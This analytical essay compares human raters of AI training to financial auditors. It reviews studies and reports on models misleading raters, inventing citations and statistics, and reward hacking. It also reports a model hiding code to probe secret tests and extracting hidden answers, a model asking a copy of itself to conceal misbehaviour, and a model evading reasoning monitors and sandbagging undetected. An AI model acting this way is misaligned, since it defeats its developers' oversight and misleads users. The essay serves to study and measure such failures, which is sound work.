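At Calder Pumps, the finance director prepares the records that the auditors check, can learn from past audits what they look at, and benefits from a clean opinion. A language model writes both the answer and the evidence for it, such as a quotation or a list of sources. Training reinforces answers that raters approve of, so the model adapts to their habits. The director gets one verdict a year, but a model in training gets thousands, so it can adapt much faster.

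AI companies know that people adapt to checks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays a report by 404 Media, describes rules for reviewers who look for contractors secretly using AI to do their rating. Reviewers may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make the AI use easier to hide. A model in training does get this kind of information, because every score carries information about what raters notice.

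Raters are also short of time. One rater of Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, according to the article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab describes a similar cut, after which the client withheld pay for tasks that ran over the limit. Careful checking can take much longer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) concluded that a thorough review of a single chatbot conversation can require extensive research.

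False alarms also hurt raters, so a rater's safest choice is to approve whatever looks right. Suppose she suspects an error, spends 25 minutes checking and finds that the answer was right. She is in the same position as Sam, the fictional junior auditor who went over budget and found nothing, except that Sam got a lower mark and she may not get paid. If she rejects the answer without checking and it was correct, training will make correct answers of that kind less likely.

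Some raters hardly look at the outputs. A contractor who has trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden flaws don't explain such ratings, and more time per task wouldn't prevent them.

Fraud is deliberate, but training can produce hidden errors in a model without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model sometimes gives a wrong date in a plain sentence and sometimes gives one beside an invented reference. Raters reject the plain version more often because the reference looks reassuring, so training makes invented references more common. Unlike honest mistakes in a company's accounts, the mistakes that remain after training tend to be in places where raters don't look, because training has removed more of the others.

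### Rising approval with no fewer flaws

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are flawed. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers and catch 80% of the flawed ones. Training then changes the kinds of flaws the model produces, so that raters catch only 20% of the flawed answers, but 300 answers are still flawed.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 560 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
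| Flawed answers approved | 60 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| All answers approved | 620 (62%) | 800 (80%) |
| Flawed share of approved answers | 10% | 30% |

After the shift, the raters approve flawed answers at the same rate as correct ones, so 30% of the approved answers are flawed, the same share as if nobody had reviewed them.

If training had instead corrected all 300 flawed answers, raters would also have approved 800 of the 1,000. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see it rise from 62% to 80% in both cases.

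Real training probably corrects some flaws and hides others. Suppose it corrects 150 of the 300 flawed answers and makes the flaws in the other 150 hard to spot. Raters again approve 800 answers, and 15% of those are flawed. Answers have improved overall, since 30% were flawed before training and 15% are now. But someone who relies on the raters' approval is worse off, because only 10% of approved answers were flawed before.

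### The first test with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when people do the rating. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and one that wrote short programs to solve set problems. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had already worked out the right answers to the questions, and an average of 34 automatic tests checked each program.

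The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers didn't have enough ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

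Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

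| Task and training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that raters approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar passages | 6 points | 41% before, 65% after | 43% before, 59% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9 points | 47% before, 70% after | 41% before, 48% after |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14 points | 30% before, 48% after | 31% before, 46% after |

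Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the increase. Laziness does not explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

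In the first row, raters did little better than chance before training and worse than chance after it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and few people can read that much in three minutes. The experiment therefore tested raters who could check only part of the evidence, like an auditor who samples 60 of 8,000 invoices.

The model had invented evidence before training too, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing. One rater approved a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read and made fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, so raters relied more on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. One such program passed every test the raters wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set. Unlike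 Calder's finance director, who could read about the auditors' checks in the published standard, the model never saw the raters' checks. Its programs got past them because training had rewarded it for passing similar ones.

### What was wrong with the experiment

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of its usual length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all. So the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98%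 of the time and argue for it.

The critics then gave the full passages to a newer model and to the reward model, and asked the newer model to reason before answering. They did this only for the Chatbot Arena version. Training raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result looks fragile even with the cut passages.

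*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who said they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, though they agreed that the largest AI companies may be able to avoid this.

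The reply's point about time is reasonable, since a person with 15 minutes for 500 words can't read every source. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads raters, though they suggest what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and its scorer cannot recognise one. Training may be less likely to produce misleading answers when the model can find correct ones, just as a company that can meet its profit target by selling pumps has less need to invent sales.

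The critique also leaves some of the evidence unrefuted. The critics did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three versions. For programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Users' approval can mislead the developer of a widely used AI product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt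 slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

So some reviewers did notice a problem, and the approval figures outweighed their concerns. But flattery is easier to notice than an invented statistic, and thumbs-up ratings come from users, not paid raters. Fluri and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has misled people in practice, but they doubt that the evidence shows the same for training on paid raters' ratings.

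*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is an earlier study of the same kind of training, with simulated users. It reports that models learned to manipulate users for good ratings in ways that standard tests may not detect.

In experiments on shopping advice, better ratings also didn't always mean better results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but also increased misleading language, such as unverified claims. *RLHS* (2025) found that ratings rose during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell. For example, the model learned to claim that a product had 8K resolution when it didn't. That experiment used a small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about stronger ones.

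Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the same pattern in invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve publicly available models, some of which had not yet been through post-training, the stage that turns models into assistants. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models without post-training and 56.7% in those with it. He also built a simple scorer that measured only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were, and not whether they existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

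We would expect this if raters reward citations without checking them, but Naboulsi does not claim to have proved that explanation. He had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, supplying citations, real or not, when a prompt asked for them. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication changed.

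A 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, which Naboulsi also summarises, looked for correct answers that more advanced models had reached by invalid shortcuts, such as working backwards from a guessed answer. The rate of such answers rose from 2.2% on easy science and mathematics problems to 37.4% on the hardest. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. The rise with difficulty fits the disputed experiment, which suggested that a model is more likely to exploit its scorer when it is hard to succeed honestly.

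Qi and colleagues trained a frontier model on 80 tasks they chose because a model could cheat on them. The misbehaviour spread well beyond those tasks, but in the company's usual automated audit the model looked as well behaved overall as it had at the start. The study shows that a model can pass a routine check after its behaviour has got worse, but not how common this is in normal training, because the researchers picked tasks that would bring out cheating.

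Not every study found that training on people's preferences makes models more deceptive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models responded to harmful requests with answers that looked compliant but were useless. Models trained only to imitate good answers did this slightly more often than models with preference training, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The comparison included only about half a dozen models, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Faking a harmful answer is also a different behavior from making a wrong answer look right.

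Studies of how people respond to AI help explain why raters might reward the wrong things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the instruction that made AI most persuasive was to concentrate on facts and evidence. But in one experiment, when GPT-4.5 followed that instruction, the accuracy of its claims fell from 70% to 56%. Raters with little time may be swayed by a mass of facts in the same way, though the study's participants were judging political arguments rather than rating answers for training.

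Feedback can make people more careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant became much less persuasive when participants were told it was unreliable. A rater who never learns which approvals were mistaken doesn't get that feedback. The participants had no financial reason to get the answers right, so raters whose pay depends on accuracy might be less trusting from the start.

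### When cheating changes the measurement

Even a test with automatic scoring can give a misleading result if the model finds a way around it. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

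| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The result therefore depends mainly on what cheating METR noticed and how it counted it. The lowest estimate could still be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as a success. The higher ones are unreliable because, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

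Unlike a rater, METR was measuring a finished model, and its verdict did not feed back into training. METR thinks the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But METR depended on the developer, much as auditors depend on their clients. OpenAI supplied the access, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. By contrast, Calder can't stop its auditor from publishing an unfavourable opinion, though it can replace the auditor.

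METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since a developer that catches this kind of conduct would probably catch worse. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The fall in the PCAOB's 2025 findings raises a similar doubt. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether an AI model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and that an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

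## The case that raters have means auditors lack

Calder's auditors see one set of accounts a year, and they can't rerun the year to see whether the results repeat. A rater can put the same question to a model fifty times and run any program it writes. Her employer can mix known mistakes into her work to learn how many she catches, or give her a second AI model that looks for faults. If these methods work well, the auditors' low detection rate is a poor guide to how much raters will miss.

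### Asking the model again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time it is run. A model that gives the same date for a treaty in 49 runs out of 50 probably has some basis for it, while one that gives nine different dates is guessing. An auditor can't test Calder's finance director this way, because the director tells the same story about Northgate every time.

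Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained an AI checker at Google DeepMind to search the web and judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the most common verdict. That verdict was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, so disagreement between runs is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

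But rerunning the checker warns of fewer than half its mistakes. The percentages imply that it got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 doubtful ones. In the other 125 cases, most of the runs agreed on the wrong verdict. Rerunning can reveal a guess, but not an error that a model makes every time, and a model may invent statistics every time if training has rewarded it for doing so.

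### Letting a machine check

Some outputs can be checked without human judgement. Running a program shows whether it returns the right result, and a proof assistant, which is software for checking mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Confident prose doesn't affect either check. Calder's auditors have few checks this good, and the nearest is probably looking up the balance on the bank's own website.

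A machine checks only what someone has told it to check. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 2,682 of 14,446 bug fixes by AI agents (18.6%) passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but failed a stronger set, even though people had screened the original tests for fairness. Some of the stronger tests may require more than the bug report asked for, so the true figure could be lower. Proof assistants have a similar gap, since a person still has to judge whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the question.

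A model can also attack the check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer from METR's hidden source code. And for many outputs, nobody has a check to run. No program can determine whether a summary of a contract leaves out an important clause, or whether medical advice suits the patient who asked for it.

### Planting known flaws

Nobody knows how many frauds a year's audits missed, but a developer can measure how often its raters miss flaws by planting flawed answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose raters catch 80 of 100 planted answers and reject 60 flawed answers that nobody planted. If they catch both kinds equally often, the model produced about 60/0.8 = 75 flawed answers, and 15 got through. Dyck and colleagues relied on the collapse of Arthur Andersen to make a comparable estimate for fraud.

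The calculation underestimates the number of flawed answers if the planted flaws are easier to see than the real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, training left 300 flawed answers of a kind that raters caught only 20% of the time, so they rejected 60. If the developer went on planting flaws of the old kind, raters would catch 80% of those, and the formula would still give 75 flawed answers. The developer would believe that raters had missed 15 flawed answers when they had missed 240.

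*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Like the side letter in the desk of Northgate's owner, an omission leaves little on the page to notice. Litvak doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

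Planted errors can also test the people who supervise AI raters. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI panel's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they saw a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised them in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one.

### AI critics

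An AI critic is a model that reads another model's output and lists its faults. OpenAI reported an early success in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The critics caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They raised fewer false alarms than the critic, but more than contractors working without one.

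McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, a second contractor judged a "flawless" answer that poorly 6% of the time. A second look was therefore about four times as likely to find a serious problem when the critic had flagged the answer, though about three in four of the critic's reports were false or minor.

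The DeepMind study is the best recent evidence on how such help affects raters. Jain and colleagues recruited people online to judge the same 1,918 sentences. They then gave the raters only the sentences where the checker's runs disagreed most, and kept the checker's verdict on the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of several raters | 80.6% |
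| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with raters deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

The last arrangement makes about 70 fewer mistakes than the checker alone. These figures count missed errors and false alarms together, so they don't show which kind fell.

Seeing search results and quotations raised an individual rater's accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the checker was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no reliable net gain. By a later round, raters had improved with practice. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full output made them less accurate than having no help.

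Shen and colleagues counted flaws and false alarms separately, but they studied AI reviewers working without a person. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, at three levels of effort. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. By the stronger tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the fixes were wrong and 35 correct. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong fixes and 9% of the correct ones. More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong fixes.

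Suppose reviewers with those rates checked 1,000 fixes, of which 167 were wrong, the proportion Shen and colleagues found for this kind of code. They would reject about 69 wrong fixes and 71 correct ones, so half the rejections would be mistakes. The share of accepted fixes that were wrong would drop from 16.7% to about 11%. This may still be worth doing, since a review by the most expensive model costs about nine cents. The rates are uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked.

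Several AI critics are better than one (Litvak's 93 against 71), but they are less independent than several people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists graded 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, and no human had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points. But two AI reviewers made the same points 21% of the time, against 3% for two humans. Auditors have a similar problem when the sources they compare have talked to each other.

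Another method has two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on scientific topics that few people know well. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single model argued for one answer, a setup meant to imitate training on human ratings. However, random guessing would score 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Weaker AI models gained little as judges and sometimes did worse after a debate, which matters because developers use AI models for most of the scoring.

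Debate and critics also become less effective as the models they check improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that tested supervision methods on four games. Debate was the most successful, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What would count as a tip

Tips expose far more fraud than external audits do, so adding ways to inspect AI outputs may be the wrong lesson to draw. For AI, something like a tip would have to come from inside the model, or from people who see what its answers lead to.

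Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that writes "I can't solve this, so I'll make the test pass" reveals its misconduct as plainly as a hotline caller reporting fraud. However, Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this source of evidence valuable but "fragile".

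OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, bore them out. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

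OpenAI stressed that its evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But passages of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, report that the company's standard tests also showed a decline. If the monitors relied on the written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behaviour. OpenAI concluded that auditors of AI models need methods beyond reading this text.

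Astra's design adds to the worry because it reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing any text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra itself alarmed them less than the prospect of other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

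A developer can instead train a model to report on itself. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession, that says whether it followed its instructions. The confession is scored only on its honesty. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can admit breaking its instructions without lowering the score for its original answer.

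They argue that honesty is the easier way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so training favours cheating. If it cheats and then denies it, the denial might also fool the scorer half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the scorer can easily verify the admission. Training therefore favours the truth as long as the scorer accepts a true confession more than half the time.

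In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write letters whose sentences had exact word counts, using a weak scoring model that counted badly. The trained model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, which fooled the scorer. The scorer got worse at spotting wrong answers during training, yet the trained model's confessions, graded by the same scorer, became almost perfectly accurate. That is encouraging, because a made-up word count is the kind of false reassurance that misled raters.

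Three weaknesses remain. The OpenAI researchers found that a model failed to confess more often when it had misunderstood a task than when it had broken the rules deliberately, and it can't report an error it hasn't recognised. They also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions it is asked. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), a model trained to admit factual mistakes went on to admit secret goals almost every time, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. But the researchers had written those goals into its instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had read.

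Confessions may also depend on chance differences between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times by the same procedure, rewarding only correct answers to arithmetic puzzles. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Because the training didn't reward admissions, this doesn't contradict the OpenAI result. It suggests that developers can't count on honest reports unless they train for them and measure them in each new model.

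Some tips about fraud are false, and models also sometimes confess to faults they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly confessed to four of them, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. If 20 of 1,000 answers hid a real fault, even a 2.5% rate would produce about 25 false confessions, more than the number of real faults.

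**Reports from users.** Customers who report a fraud presumably often do so because something has gone wrong for them. Users will also notice when a program crashes, but they may never look up an invented reference. Even DeepMind's raters, who had searched the web to check the sentences they were given, individually misjudged a quarter of them. Users may also reward a fault, as the GPT-4o episode of 2025 showed when they liked the flattering version. There is much less evidence on what user reports reveal than on reasoning or confessions, and these reports probably work best for failures that cause quick and visible harm.

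### Who hires the raters

Developers choose their own raters, often through contracting firms, and decide what to do with the ratings. On paper this is worse than Calder's arrangement, where outside directors choose the auditor, who publishes an opinion.

During training, though, the conflict of interest is milder than it looks. Calder's finance director falsifies the accounts and also works for the company that pays the auditor. A model doesn't choose or pay its raters, and careless ratings leave the developer with a worse product. Raters at this stage resemble internal auditors more than external ones. The conflict becomes serious when a developer uses ratings to decide whether to release a model, because it then has a commercial reason to want favourable ones.

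From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large developer of frontier AI models to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on the developer's safety framework, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer and that the payment can't depend on the results. The developer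 must publish a summary of the report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Large developers must also run a tip line, in the form of an anonymous internal reporting process, and send monthly updates to employees who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

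The fee rule removes the crudest pressure on the auditor, but a developer can presumably still hire someone else next year. In the Indian pollution experiment, auditors reported far more truthfully when the plants no longer chose or paid them, though other rules changed too. The Illinois audit also doesn't replace raters, because an auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its safety framework even if its raters had approved many wrong answers.

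### Measurements that would decide between the two cases

To check whether training hides flaws, a developer could take random samples of answers that raters approved before and after a round of training, and give both to specialists with unlimited time and access to every source. If the share of flawed answers fell, the raters' methods would be working. If approval rose while that share held steady or grew, raters would be in the auditors' position. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, the developer would need about 690 answers in each sample. At an hour each, that is about 1,400 hours of work, far less than the thousands of forensic examinations that a similar experiment on company audits would need. The method fails only where specialists can't establish the truth either, and in those cases the question would remain unresolved.

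Comparing how often raters catch planted flaws with how often they catch the flaws that specialists find in the same samples could show whether planted flaws give an accurate catch rate. Critics need a harder test than they usually get. The wrong fixes that Shen and colleagues used were ordinary mistakes, not the work of a model trained to get them past those reviewers. A developer should measure how many flaws its critic catches and how many false alarms it raises, train a model against that critic, and then measure both again.

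For tips, researchers could build the table that ACFE can't, because they would know the total number of cases. They could train models to misbehave in known ways, then record whether the written reasoning, a confession, a user or an ordinary rater revealed each case first, and how many cases nobody found. They would have to repeat this over many training runs, because the small models varied so much, and count false confessions as well as true ones.

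Measuring the value of independence would require an experiment like the Indian one. An outside body would randomly assign the same outputs to raters paid by the developer and raters paid from a common fund, then have specialists recheck some of both groups' verdicts. Both groups would need to judge a model shortly before its release, when the developer has the most to gain from a lenient verdict.
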